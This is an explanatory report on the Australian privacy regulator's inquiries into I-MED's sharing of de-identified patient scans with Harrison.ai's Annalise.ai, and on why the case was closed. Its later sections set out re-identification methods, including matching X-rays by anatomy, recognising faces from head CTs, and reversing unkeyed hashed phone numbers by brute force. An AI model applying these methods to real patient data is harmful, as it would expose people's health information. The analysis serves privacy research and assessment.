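# The OAIC's inquiries into I-MED Radiology's sharing of patient scans with Harrison.ai

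## What did I-MED share with Harrison.ai, and why did the privacy regulator step in?

I-MED Radiology Network Limited (I-MED) is Australia's largest provider of medical imaging. Between April 2020 and January 2022 it gave millions of patient scans, and the radiologists' reports on them, to Annalise.ai, a company it had set up with the Sydney start-up Harrison.ai to build software that reads scans. I-MED did not tell the patients or ask their permission. Press reports in September 2024 made the arrangement widely known, and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, began asking questions within a day. On 31 July 2025 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, announced that she would take no action because she judged that I-MED had removed enough identifying detail that privacy law no longer covered the data.

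### The companies and their joint venture

I-MED runs 250 clinics and carries out more than 6 million procedures a year, from plain X-rays to MRI, according to the OAIC. In 2024 its owner, the investment firm Permira, was looking for a buyer at up to $3 billion, according to *Patients' Scan Data Used to Train AI Without Their Knowledge* (2024), the Crikey report by Cam Wilson that started the affair. Wilson noted that I-MED's store of images and its stake in an AI business helped support that price.

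Harrison.ai is a much younger company, founded in 2018 by the brothers Aengus and Dimitry Tran. Its first product helped IVF clinics choose embryos. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that Blackbird Ventures and the hospital group Ramsay Healthcare had invested in the company, and that Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla, joined its board in 2023.

I-MED and Harrison.ai announced Annalise.ai on 10 December 2019. In I-MED's media release, *Annalise.ai* (2019), the company's chief medical officer, Ron Shnier, promised that the venture's neural networks would train on "millions of labelled anonymised imaging data". Aengus Tran said Harrison.ai would gain access to one of the world's largest and most varied collections of medical images. The plan was therefore public from the start to anyone who read the release.

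I-MED supplied the data and owned part of the company that received it, so it had a financial interest in whatever that company built from its patients' scans. It was also a customer. In July 2021, I-MED (2021) announced that it was using the venture's first product, the chest X-ray reader Annalise CXR, in its own clinics. Harrison.ai later absorbed Annalise.ai. In the merger announcement, *Harrison.ai and Annalise.ai unite as one company to accelerate global growth*, Aengus Tran said he looked forward to working with I-MED, which he described as "a Harrison shareholder and board member".

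The National Reconstruction Fund Corporation (NRFC), a federal investment fund, has since put $32 million into Harrison.ai, partly to keep its operations in Australia. The company has nonetheless cut Australian jobs while expanding in the United States, as Information Age reported in *Taxpayer-backed Harrison.ai cuts jobs in Australia* (2026).

### Why the software needed reports as well as scans

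A diagnostic model of this kind is a neural network. Developers train it on a very large number of scans, each with labels listing what it contains, such as a collapsed lung or a pacemaker, and adjust the model when its predictions are wrong. Without labels, the model learns very little about disease from the scans. Radiologists' reports are the obvious source of labels. *Chest radiographs and machine learning* (Jones, Buchlak and colleagues, 2021), a review by staff of I-MED, Annalise.ai and Harrison.ai, explained that developers often use language software to turn written reports into labels, and that the results can be inaccurate, partly because radiologists word things differently. Annalise.ai took more care with its brain CT model. *Effects of a comprehensive brain computed tomography deep learning model* (Buchlak, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reported that 143 radiologists from Vietnam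 labelled the scans. Between three and eight of them examined each scan, along with the original report and the patient's age and sex.

The number of scans matters because many findings are rare. Buchlak and colleagues kept a finding in the brain model only if at least 50 training cases showed it, so a condition that appears on one scan in 5,000 would need about 250,000 scans to qualify. The scans also need to be varied. Doctors treat some collapsed lungs by inserting a chest drain, and Jones and colleagues warned that a model can learn to spot the drain instead of the collapse. Such a model performs poorly on patients without a drain, whose collapsed lung a doctor may not have noticed yet. Harrison.ai wanted I-MED as a partner because a chain with 250 clinics and years of stored reports can supply enough scans and enough variety.

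### How many scans?

Published figures for the data range from hundreds of thousands to nearly 30 million. They measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Whose scans | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 821,681 images from 520,014 cases | Chest X-rays that trained Annalise CXR, as described in 2021 | Several datasets, including I-MED's | A study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, via Crikey |
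| 782,000 studies | Chest X-rays behind the same product, in later company material | Datasets from "three continents" | Harrison.ai, via Information Age |
| 212,484 scans of 168,326 patients | Brain CTs that trained a second model | One private Australian radiology group, unnamed | Buchlak and colleagues |
| Less than 30 million studies, with a similar volume of reports | Everything I-MED sent from April 2020 to January 2022 | I-MED's | OAIC |

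Wilson had to rely on outside sources. The best was the 2021 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which Annalise.ai had funded and which tested the chest X-ray model against radiologists on 124 findings. Jones and colleagues gave the model's average score as 0.956, against 0.713 for the radiologists, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The study also listed the training data, which had more images than cases because one chest examination often produces two or more pictures. I-MED's images came from "hundreds of imaging clinics" and dated from 2004 to 2019, but Crikey found no breakdown of how many images were I-MED's and how many came from other datasets. Wilson therefore wrote of "potentially hundreds of thousands of patients", and other outlets repeated the estimate as a number of scans.

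That was a reasonable estimate of the data used to train one product, but it was far too low as an estimate of what had left I-MED, and nobody outside the companies could have known. The OAIC was able to ask about the transfer itself, which included CT scans and ultrasounds as well as X-rays. It counted studies, each of which is one complete imaging session for one patient and may contain several images. Even if all 520,014 chest cases had come from I-MED, they would amount to less than 2 per cent of 30 million studies. The brain scans would add less than 1 per cent if I-MED was the radiology group that the paper leaves unnamed. That is plausible, because I-MED employed two of the paper's authors, as Crikey noted.

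The OAIC gave only an upper limit, "less than 30 million" studies, and did not say how many patients were involved. There must be fewer patients than studies, since many patients have more than one scan. At roughly 6 million procedures a year, I-MED would need about five years to produce 30 million studies, but the transfers lasted less than two. This suggests that, if the true total was anywhere near 30 million, most of the studies came from I-MED's archive of scans taken before the project began.

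The larger figure became public only when the OAIC closed the case. The argument of September 2024 took place without it.

### September 2024

Early that month, the industry minister, Ed Husic, had cited Harrison.ai as an example of AI that "doesn't necessarily pose a risk" when he launched the government's proposed safeguards for AI.

Crikey published Wilson's report on Thursday 19 September. Wilson had found no public evidence that I-MED had sought its patients' consent. I-MED's privacy statement mentioned sharing data with research bodies but did not mention training AI. Wilson had been trying to reach both companies since Monday by email, text message, phone and LinkedIn, and neither had answered his questions.

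The OAIC learned of the story on 19 September and opened its inquiries the next day. A spokesperson for the Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, said training AI models on health information "raises privacy concerns about the lawful handling of personal information" and called for reform of the privacy laws. The Greens also raised concerns. Wilson (2024) covered the reaction for Crikey on 20 September in *I-MED, harrison.ai silent as Mark Dreyfus raises privacy concerns*, and Information Age covered it the following week.

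Also on 20 September, Crikey published a leaked email in which a Harrison.ai executive tried to calm the company's investors (Wilson, 2024, *Harrison.ai email leak shifts blame over patient consent to I-MED*). The executive wrote that questions of patient consent and privacy were "not matters for Harrison to respond ...". Crikey is the only source for the email. Outlets that repeated the line, such as the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak in *Australia's largest medical imaging provider under probe for data breach*, credited Crikey.

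The executive's position had some logic. I-MED had dealt with the patients and passed on their data, so any duty to inform or ask them fell first on I-MED. But the position was awkward because I-MED part-owned Harrison.ai and had supplied the data Harrison.ai had boasted about.

In a public statement issued the same Friday, Harrison.ai said the data it received for research and development "is de-identified, cannot be re-identified, and is encrypted", and that its work complied with privacy law. "Cannot be re-identified" is an absolute claim, stronger than the OAIC would eventually accept. I-MED declined to comment when Van Boom covered the story for the business site Capital Brief in *Privacy commissioner to examine I-MED for collecting data to train AI*. On the day the case closed, I-MED maintained in its *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai* (2025) that it had shared only de-identified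 data, had followed frameworks from the OAIC and the national science agency CSIRO, and had "proactively engaged" with the inquiries.

### Why it was a matter for the privacy regulator

Annalise CXR is legally a medical device, so the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates it in Australia. TGA officials briefed the health minister, Mark Butler, in November 2024, in a document since released as TGA's *Unauthorised use of patient information to train artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). The product had been on the register of approved devices since September 2020, and the officials saw no compliance problem with its supply. Device law has a privacy rule, but it covers only how the software handles data where that is relevant to the device's safety and performance. The TGA explained that how a manufacturer obtains its training data falls outside device law and is a matter for clinical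 practice and for privacy law, which the OAIC enforces.

The OAIC enforces the Privacy Act 1988, which protects *personal information*, meaning information or an opinion about an identified or reasonably identifiable individual. Health information is a type of *sensitive information*, which the Act protects more strictly, but it must first be personal information. If nobody can reasonably work out whose chest an X-ray shows, the X-ray is not health information under the Act, even if it reveals a lot about the person's lungs.

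The Act's working rules are the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), and the OAIC had three of them in mind:

- Under APP 1, an organisation must have a clear and up-to-date policy on how it manages personal information.
- Under APP 5, it must take reasonable steps to notify people about the information it collects on them and what it does with it.
- Under APP 6, it may use or disclose personal information only for the purpose for which it collected it, unless the person consents or an exception applies.

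APP 6 was the main concern. I-MED scans people to diagnose them, so training a commercial product is a *secondary use*, meaning a use for another purpose. One exception allows secondary uses that the person would reasonably expect, but for sensitive information the new purpose must also relate directly to the original one. In September 2024, an OAIC spokesperson said that with AI training it might in many cases be "difficult to establish that such a secondary use was within reasonable expectations" (Wilson, 2024, *OAIC probing I-MED for handing private medical data to harrison.ai*). The companies' defence was de-identification, which means altering data so that it is no longer about an identifiable person. The spokesperson said this is "context dependent and may be difficult to achieve".

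Those were remarks to the press, made before the OAIC had seen any data. It had begun *preliminary inquiries* under section 42(2) of the Act, in which it gathers information to decide whether to open an investigation. In a formal investigation under section 40(2), the Commissioner can compel a company to produce documents and rule on whether it broke the law. The OAIC's *Statement on closure of preliminary inquiries with I-MED, Harrison.ai and Annalise* confirmed that the regulator had neither opened an investigation nor compelled any documents, so it was relying on what the companies chose to provide. Some coverage confused these inquiries with an investigation. Cuevas Crespo's *Australia's Imaging Giant I-MED Under Investigation for Alleged Data Breach*, for example, reported that the OAIC had initiated an investigation.

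The inquiries ran until 7 April 2025 and covered I-MED, Harrison.ai and Annalise.ai. I-MED did not dispute that it had shared the scans without telling patients. It argued that it did not have to notify them or seek their consent, because the scans were no longer personal information by the time they reached Annalise.ai and the APPs no longer applied. The OAIC therefore focused on what the data contained, how it had moved between the companies, and what I-MED had done to de-identify it before sending it.

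## How were the scans de-identified, and why did the OAIC close the case?

I-MED's defence depended on how it processed the files before they left its systems. The OAIC says that to de-identify data, an organisation has to remove personal details such as a name, address or date of birth, then remove or alter anything else that could identify the person, such as a rare characteristic or an unusual combination of ordinary ones. In its report of 31 July 2025, the OAIC listed six steps that I-MED took. It described each in a line or less and published almost no settings, so readers have to infer part of the process from general guidance on the techniques.

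### The six steps

I-MED first separated the patient data from the underlying dataset. This step did not remove anything from the records, but it presumably meant that the later steps ran on a copy, away from the clinical system in which staff look patients up by name.

Text recognition software then searched the records for writing in the images, so that a later step could remove it. Medical images often contain such writing. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of an X-ray that includes a plate with the patient's name on it. Deleting the name from the database would not remove it from the X-ray, where it is stored as part of the picture.

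The third step was hashing, which replaces a value with a fixed-length code computed from it. I-MED used two hashing techniques, which the OAIC did not name, apparently one for unique identifiers such as patient ID numbers and one for names, addresses and phone numbers. *De-identification and the Privacy Act* (2018), the OAIC's general guidance, says organisations usually hash identifiers instead of deleting them so that they can link records. If the same name always produces the same code, a developer can tell that two scans belong to one patient without learning who the patient is.

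Next, I-MED moved each date to a random one within a set number of years. Dates can identify people because, for example, a colleague who remembers the day someone had a scan could search for it. Garfinkel and colleagues describe moving all the dates in a person's record by the same amount, so that a five-day hospital stay still lasts five days. They warn that an intruder may still learn something from the interval. The OAIC did not say whether I-MED kept intervals intact.

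The fifth step dealt with outliers, people who stand out because a value in their record is rare. I-MED merged certain fields into large groups. One way to do this is *top and bottom coding*, which puts all values above an upper limit into one open-ended category and all values below a lower limit into another. US health privacy rules, for example, group everyone over 89 as "age 90 or older", which makes a town's only 97-year-old harder to identify.

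Finally, I-MED blanked out text in the images. The OAIC says this covered text "within or within 10% from the boundary of an image scan", an unclear phrase that seems to mean text anywhere in the image as well as around the edge, where patient details often appear.

The following record is an illustration. The patient, the codes, the length of the date shift and the age limit are all invented.

| Part of the record | I-MED's original | Copy for Annalise.ai | Step responsible |
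|---|---|---|---|
| Patient ID | 4471902 | 9f3c61… | Hashing |
| Name | Joan Whitlock | b71e08… | Hashing |
| Phone | 0491 570 006 | 2ad94c… | Hashing |
| Age | 97 | 90 or older | Aggregation |
| First chest X-ray | 3 March 2017 | 19 April 2018 | Date-shifting, by 412 days |
| Second chest X-ray | 17 March 2017 | 3 May 2018 | Date-shifting, by 412 days |
| Writing in the corner of the X-ray | WHITLOCK J 4471902 | Black box | Text recognition, then redaction |
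| Radiologist's finding | Small collapse of the right lung | Unchanged | None |
| Picture of the chest | Lungs, heart and ribs | Unchanged | None |

Someone who opened the copy would not see the patient's name, but would learn that the patient was 90 or older, had two chest X-rays a fortnight apart, and had a partly collapsed lung. The copy keeps the chest image and the finding unchanged because the software is trained on them. This leaves open whether an image of someone's body can itself identify them.

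### Controls on the recipient

Altering the data is only one way to lower the risk. An organisation can also restrict who gets the data and what they may do with it, and the OAIC's 2018 guidance states that such controls can work better than changing the data and preserve more of its usefulness. I-MED's contract put four duties on Annalise.ai:

- It could not do anything that would make the patient data reasonably identifiable.
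- It could not disclose or publish the data for any purpose.
- It had to store the data in a secure environment.
- It had to tell I-MED if it received any patient's personal information by accident.

The ban on disclosure mainly protects against outsiders. Re-identifying a patient usually requires matching the scans to a second source that contains names, such as a leaked appointment list, and few people can try this if the scans stay inside one company. The ban on re-identification covers those few, but it is only a promise and doesn't make the matching harder. I-MED also part-owned Annalise.ai, so it would have been enforcing these terms against its own venture. The OAIC did not comment on that.

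I-MED also wrote a Data De-identification Policy and Approach to guide the sharing. The OAIC gave the document's title and purpose but none of its contents. When I-MED said it had followed frameworks from the OAIC and CSIRO, it probably meant the *De-identification Decision-Making Framework* (2017). The OAIC and CSIRO's data science arm, Data61, adapted that framework from a British guide.

OAIC staff checked samples of scans and other patient data and found no identifiable personal information. I-MED and Annalise.ai supplied the samples, and the OAIC did not give their size or explain how the companies chose them. Checking a sample can show that the process generally worked, but it is a poor way to find rare failures in such a large dataset. If one study in 100,000 still had a name on it, a collection of 30 million would contain about 300 such studies, but a random sample of 1,000 would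 have only about a 1 per cent chance of including one. Checking samples also does not test whether someone could match the records to another source. Garfinkel and colleagues suggest re-identification studies for that purpose, and the OAIC mentioned none.

### The comparison with NIST

The OAIC then compared I-MED's practices with those of NIST, whose guidance has no legal force in Australia but is widely known. It found that I-MED's approach reflected "many of the practices endorsed by" the institute, and it listed six:

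- use of the Five Safes;
- separation of I-MED's and Annalise.ai's computing environments;
- a data use agreement, meaning a binding contract on what the recipient may do;
- prescriptive standards, which set out a fixed procedure to follow;
- removal or transformation of all direct identifiers;
- top and bottom coding and the grouping of outliers.

The *Five Safes* is a checklist from the United Kingdom, where a national statistical agency used it to judge proposals from outside researchers. It has five questions. Is this an appropriate use of the data (safe projects)? Can the people involved be trusted with it (safe people)? Could the data itself identify someone (safe data)? Does the place where it is kept prevent unauthorised use (safe settings)? Could the results identify someone (safe outputs)? In Garfinkel and colleagues' example, a project passes on four counts but should still not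 go ahead because the facility holding the data has poor security.

I-MED's processing steps relate to the safety of the data, and its contract relates to the safety of the people and the setting. The OAIC did not report how I-MED answered the other two questions, which for a project like this one would be whether training a commercial product was an appropriate use of patients' scans and whether the finished model could reveal anything about those patients.

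The OAIC did not name the NIST document, but its terms closely match those of *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, by Garfinkel and colleagues. NIST published the final version in September 2023, 20 months after I-MED's last transfer. I-MED could have worked from a draft, though the OAIC claimed only a resemblance to the NIST document. The US government technology site MeriTalk dates one draft to 2016, and the second draft already listed the Five Safes as a keyword.

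The resemblance is also looser than the list suggests, because Garfinkel and colleagues present several of these practices as options with drawbacks. They note that following a prescriptive standard typically gives no mathematical assurance that the data is private. I-MED also hashed direct identifiers, which they advise against. InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup* reported that I-MED had used a process "endorsed by NIST". This is an overstatement, because the OAIC made the comparison and nothing in its report suggests that NIST ever examined I-MED's process.

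### Why the data fell outside the Act

The case for closing the inquiries can be set out in five steps:

1. The APPs apply only to personal information.
2. Information is personal only if it is about someone who is identified or reasonably identifiable.
3. After I-MED's processing, and with its controls in place, the risk of re-identification was sufficiently low.
4. The patients were therefore not reasonably identifiable, and the data was not personal information.
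5. The APPs therefore did not apply to the sharing, and I-MED did not have to notify patients or seek their consent.

The first two steps come from the Privacy Act. The third is a judgement that depends on what "reasonably" means, and the last two follow if that judgement is right.

Under the OAIC's 2018 guidance, a person is reasonably identifiable if it is technically possible to identify them and there is a reasonable likelihood that someone will. If identifying someone would be so impractical that there is "almost no likelihood of it occurring", the information will generally not count as personal. In the I-MED report, the OAIC named cost, difficulty, practicality and likelihood as relevant factors. The 2018 guidance also lists others, including what else the holder knows, what motive anyone might have to try, and how much harm would result.

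The test therefore depends on who holds the data. To find Joan Whitlock, an outsider would need to get hold of a file that Annalise.ai had promised not to share, find a second source with her name in it, and match the two despite the altered dates and age. Each step takes effort, which makes an attempt less likely. If Annalise.ai had put the file on a public website, the first step would be unnecessary and the answer might change. This is why the OAIC's guidance reserves open publication for data that has been through "an extremely robust de-identification process". Kind's finding was about data shared with Annalise.ai under contract, and it would not automatically apply if someone else held the same scans.

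Kind accepted that I-MED's steps "could not entirely remove the risk of re-identification", and the law does not require them to. Under the OAIC's guidance, the risk must be "very low", but when the OAIC closed the case it called the risk "sufficiently low". It quoted the stricter wording just before its conclusion, so it probably meant the same standard. The OAIC put no figure on the risk and did not explain how it weighed the factors, so the third step is hard for an outsider to check.

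The five steps also leave out whether I-MED needed permission to de-identify the scans. The scans were personal information until I-MED processed them, and processing them for a commercial project itself looks like a secondary use. The 2018 guidance treats de-identification as a "normal business practice" for the purposes of the APPs, including APP 6. On that view, I-MED did not need permission to de-identify the scans, just as it did not need permission to share the de-identified scans. The I-MED report does not discuss this point, although the outcome depends on it.

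### The records sent by mistake

During the transfers, Annalise.ai found "a very small number of instances" in which de-identification had failed and I-MED had sent it personal information. It reported them to I-MED, and the information was then either deleted or properly de-identified. The OAIC then refers to "both cases", which suggests two incidents. It did not say what personal information was sent or how many patients each incident affected.

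Unlike the rest, these records were personal information when I-MED sent them, so the APPs applied. Kind set them aside as "relatively minor incidents" that the companies had identified and dealt with appropriately. Under the OAIC's guide to investigations, *Chapter 2 Commissioner initiated investigations and referrals*, the Commissioner may drop even a formal investigation if a breach is immaterial or the organisation has adequately dealt with it.

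*De-identified data and AI*, by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, called the contract terms "crucial" in handling these errors. The duty to report worked at least twice. But it depended on someone at Annalise.ai noticing a problem, so the count includes only the failures the company caught, and it may have missed others.

### What the closure means in law

The OAIC uses preliminary inquiries only to decide whether to investigate. The threshold for an investigation is low: an organisation may have interfered with someone's privacy or breached APP 1, and the Commissioner thinks an investigation is desirable. The OAIC concluded that there was no such possible interference or breach "warranting an investigation". It based that conclusion on the facts it had, and did not rule that I-MED had complied with the Act.

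The OAIC did not open an investigation, so it never used its power under section 44 to compel documents or evidence. An investigation could have led to a formal determination with published reasons, or to the OAIC asking a court to impose a penalty.

The OAIC ruled out regulatory action only "at this time" in its closure statement, and noted in its report that the Commissioner could still investigate I-MED over "these or other practices". It added that the case study was not an endorsement of I-MED's conduct or an assurance that the company complied with the APPs more broadly. The OAIC's *Privacy Folder*, a set of briefing notes from November 2025, repeated the finding and recorded no further action against the company.

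### An example, but not an endorsement

Despite that disclaimer, the OAIC called the report a "case study of good privacy practice". In her foreword, Kind wrote that it showed how planning for privacy at the start of a project can help an organisation adopt new technology while protecting people's rights.

The timing helps to explain the emphasis. In a blog post on the same day, Kind noted that the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, was about to publish an interim report on data and digital technology. Large technology companies had told the Commission's inquiry that strict enforcement of privacy law could hold back AI. I-MED gave Kind a counterexample, which she said showed "what one company did to adhere to privacy laws when developing AI models". It was an odd choice in one respect, because the same post cited a survey in which 83 per cent of Australians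 agreed that companies should seek consent before training AI on their data, and I-MED had not sought it. The disclaimer appeared in a note at the foot of the post.

The OAIC seems to have intended to recommend the method without vouching for the company that used it. Lawyers have read the report as a guide. LSJ's *What keeps organisations out of the Privacy Commissioner's sights*, an article in a magazine for lawyers, described the I-MED report and a similar one on the airline Qantas as "a practical blueprint" for advising clients. It said that formal determinations mostly show companies what they should not do, whereas these reports show what the regulator will accept. Corrs drew similar lessons but added that companies should do something I-MED had not done and tell customers how they may use de-identified data, if only to protect their own reputations.

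I-MED welcomed the report the day it came out. In its statement, the company quoted Kind's finding that the data was no longer personal information and her comment about good governance, and described its approach in 2020 as "grounded in sound data governance principles". It did not mention the records sent by mistake, the OAIC's refusal to endorse its conduct or the possibility of a later investigation.

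## Could patients still be identified from the scans?

In the OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, Kind accepted that some risk of re-identification remained but judged it low enough. That judgement depends on what the processed files still contained: the pictures, the codes that replaced names and phone numbers, and details such as a patient's diagnosis. Researchers have exploited all three kinds of information in other datasets, usually under easier conditions than an attacker would face with I-MED's files.

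### What a chest X-ray gives away

A chest X-ray with no writing on it can still be matched to another X-ray of the same person. In *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to judge whether two X-rays showed the same person. They used a public American collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, whose publisher had replaced names with numbers and blacked out personal details in the images. The network judged 95.55 per cent of 100,000 test pairs correctly. Its AUC was 0.9940, which means it would score a random same-person pair higher than a random different-person pair 99.4 per cent of the time. It relied mainly on the shape of the lungs and ribs. One version still recognised 86 per cent of pairs taken twelve years apart.

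Later systems cover more kinds of scan. *Towards All-in-One Medical Image Re-Identification* (Tian, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model for X-rays, CT, MRI and other images. When it searched X-rays of 1,000 patients from a collection it had not trained on, its closest match was the right patient 91.49 per cent of the time. It could also match a chest X-ray to the same patient's CT scan with 87.28 per cent accuracy, or 94.38 per cent after extra training on such pairs. I-MED's data included both X-rays and CT scans. If I-MED's hashing gave each patient one consistent code, an attacker who found one of a patient's studies would also have found all the others.

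Developers can alter the X-ray itself to hide whose it is. Tian and colleagues did so and cut correct matches from 91.49 to 21.23 per cent, but they do not seem to have retrained the matching models on the altered images, as a determined attacker would. Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026) did retrain them in *LAPIS*. Their matching models scored an AUC of 0.974 on unaltered X-rays and 0.791 against the best defence. Software trained on the altered images was also slightly worse at finding disease, most clearly emphysema. I-MED could not have used either method, since both appeared years after its last transfer, but the results suggest that removing text alone would not have made the X-rays anonymous.

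### From a match to a name

Matching pairs is much easier than finding one person among millions. Half the test pairs used by Packhäuser and colleagues came from the same person, whereas in a real search almost every comparison is between two different people. Their network wrongly matched 889 of 50,000 different-person pairs, or about 1.8 per cent, and correctly matched 46,434 of 50,000 same-person pairs. Suppose an attacker compares one named X-ray with a million X-rays of other people and one of the right person:

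- expected false matches: 1,000,000 × 889 ÷ 50,000 = 17,780
- expected true matches: 1 × 46,434 ÷ 50,000 = 0.93

Only about one match in 19,000 would be right.

An attacker can do better by looking only at the closest match. Using a second network, Packhäuser and colleagues found that the closest match was the right person in 99.63 per cent of searches among 25,596 images. Accuracy falls as the pool grows, though not always by much. In *Few-Shot Fingerprinting Subject Re-Identification in 3D-MRI and 2D-X-Ray* (2025), Alves, Gorgi Zadeh and colleagues report that their own model's accuracy fell from 99.10 per cent with 20 people to 92.30 per cent with 1,000, while that of Packhäuser and colleagues' model fell only from 99.25 to 98.51 per cent. *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (2026) cites a figure of 97.6 per cent from research on more than a million X-rays, although each search may have covered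 fewer.

Finding someone in I-MED's data would still be harder than in these tests, because Alves and colleagues always included the right person in the pool. Someone searching I-MED's studies would often not know whether the person was there, and the software would return a closest match either way.

A correct match only links two scans to each other. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) distinguish this linkage from re-identification, for which an attacker also needs reference scans tied to names. Packhäuser and colleagues make the same point and suggest that a named scan might come from a stolen CD, a clinic's mistake or a data breach. According to Dissent (2024), in *AU: I-MED data breach exposes tens of thousands of patient files*, Crikey reported a week after its first story on Harrison.ai that an intruder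 had opened tens of thousands of I-MED patient files using log-in details that had been online for a year. A breach that exposed images along with names would give an attacker the reference scans.

Working out whose scan an anonymous image is is harder than looking for a known person in a limited collection, because the scan could belong to almost anyone. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, which covers medical image de-identification, makes this distinction.

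### Faces in head scans

Unlike other scans, head scans can be matched to a person using a photograph instead of a named scan. CT and MRI record the head in three dimensions, so software can rebuild the face and compare it with photographs, which are far easier to find than other people's medical images. O'Sullivan‐Steben, Galarneau and Kildea (2025), in *Development of a defacing algorithm to protect the privacy*, cite a 2022 study in which face recognition matched 97 to 98 per cent of MRI scans and 78 per cent of CT scans to the right photograph.

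In their own test, they compared two CT scans taken at different times from each of 70 cancer patients. The software correctly paired the scans of 68 patients. After they cut away the upper part of the face, a step called *defacing*, it paired the scans of only three. It also wrongly matched 11 per cent of pairs from different patients, so a search of a large collection would again produce many false matches.

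The OAIC listed CT scans among the data that I-MED shared but did not say whether any were head scans. Some probably were, given Annalise.ai's brain CT product. The OAIC also did not mention defacing, which *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) calls critical for any scan that can expose a face.

Removing faces from scans was not a simple fix in 2020. O'Sullivan‐Steben and colleagues cite a later test in which five of eight public defacing tools could not process CT scans. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared four tools that can, in *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy*, and found that they vary in strength. The one that generally hid faces best also removed much of the mouth and jaw. That loss would matter less for software that reads brain scans than for planning radiotherapy.

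Defacing also does not hide the structures behind the face. *A Review on Automatic Personal Identification Using Panoramic Radiographs and Computed Tomography* includes a study that identified people from the shape of a sinus deep in the skull. The study's method picked the right person 96 per cent of the time from a reference set of 732. However, an attacker using these methods would again need a named scan.

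*An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (2026) takes a calmer view of that risk. It concludes that linkage poses a very low risk to people without noticeable abnormalities of the skull or brain, because few public collections of brain scans are tied to names. Face recognition has also become a little harder to misuse. Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants* that Microsoft has begun restricting the commercial service that produced the highest published match rates, although free alternatives exist.

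### Reversing a hashed phone number

I-MED hashed patients' phone numbers. Hash functions are designed so that nobody can run them backwards, but with an input as short as a phone number nobody needs to. An Australian mobile number is 04 followed by eight digits, which gives 10⁸, or 100 million, possibilities. An attacker who knows or guesses which standard function I-MED used can hash every possible number and look for the results in the file. At a million hashes a second, a modest rate for one computer, this takes:

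100,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 100 seconds

The invented patient Joan Whitlock's phone number, 0491 570 006, became 2ad94c… in the copy for Annalise.ai. An attacker counting up from 0400 000 000 would reach her number after about 91.6 million attempts, which would take a minute and a half. The attacker would not need a second scan or a matching network, and a phone number is often enough to find a name. Names have no such fixed range, but an attacker could test a list of likely ones in the same way.

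A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a long secret number, the key, into the calculation, so an attacker without the key cannot work out the code for even one phone number. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. The protection lasts only as long as I-MED keeps the key away from whoever holds the data.

The OAIC did not say whether either of I-MED's hashing techniques used a key. I-MED may well have used one, since the weakness of hashing without a key is well known. It may also have joined the name, address and phone number before hashing them, which would leave an attacker far more combinations to try. But if I-MED hashed phone numbers separately and without a key, anyone with the file could have re-identified many patients quickly and cheaply, and the contract would have been the only barrier. The OAIC's finding would then be hard to defend on the grounds of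 cost or difficulty.

### Age, sex and diagnosis

In September 2024, Vanessa Teague, a cryptographer at the Australian National University, told Crikey that a chest X-ray combined with details such as age and sex might narrow the possibilities to a small group of people. She called this "identifiable data at least for some people and possibly for many people". Nobody had yet published I-MED's processing steps, so she was judging this type of data rather than I-MED's method.

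A rough calculation shows why she said "some people". Australia has about 27 million people. Dividing them by sex and into 90 one-year age groups puts about 150,000 in each group, too many to identify anyone. If the scan also shows a condition that affects one person in 50,000, about three people in the group would have it. A colleague or relative who knew of the illness might recognise the patient.

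I-MED grouped some fields to hide outliers, but it could not hide a rare disease that appeared in the scan or the radiologist's finding without spoiling the data for training. The risk therefore falls mostly on people who are unusually ill. Repeat scans give an attacker more to match, and they also show disease more often. In the American X-ray collection, Paul and colleagues found disease in 50 per cent of images from patients with several studies, against 26.7 per cent for those with one.

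Teague had worked on this problem before. In August 2016 the federal Department of Health published Medicare and pharmaceutical claims for about 2.5 million Australians, a tenth of the people in the system. It gave years of birth instead of full dates, grouped locations into four broad regions, moved each patient's dates by up to 14 days and left out very rare services. Teague and two University of Melbourne colleagues, Chris Culnane and Benjamin Rubinstein, reversed the encryption of the numbers that identified doctors and other providers, using a description of the method that the department had published with the data. The OAIC (2018) later investigated. The researchers added that the department hadn't needed encryption, because it could have given each provider a random number. I-MED could also have used random numbers for its patients.

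The three researchers were also confident that they had identified a few of the patients by matching the claims with information they found online. The department replied that nobody had confirmed the matches. The OAIC found that the department had breached privacy law over the providers, but did not find that patients were reasonably identifiable. It reasoned that someone would need to know of a patient's unusual features or have a very full medical history to find them in the data. Even then the match might be wrong, because nine out of ten people were not in the data.

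That decision supports I-MED's position. People downloaded the claims about 1,500 times before the department withdrew them, and the OAIC still called the risk to patients "extremely low". Scans held by one company under contract should be safer. But the researchers who did the matching believed they had identified real people, so the precedent rests on a disputed finding. They spotted the weak encryption because the department had described it publicly. I-MED has not published its method in that detail, which makes attacks harder but also stops independent experts from finding any similar mistake.

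### How well the finding holds up

The legal test depends on what is likely in practice. Much of the research above used public collections that anyone could download and use to try to identify people, whereas I-MED shared its scans with one recipient under contract. That recipient, Annalise.ai, wanted to train software, and patients' names would not have helped.

Many people can see scans that are shared with a single recipient. If I-MED was the unnamed supplier of the brain CTs, the 143 radiologists who labelled them also saw its patients' ages and sexes. To identify a patient, they too would have needed a reason to look for that person and a way to find them.

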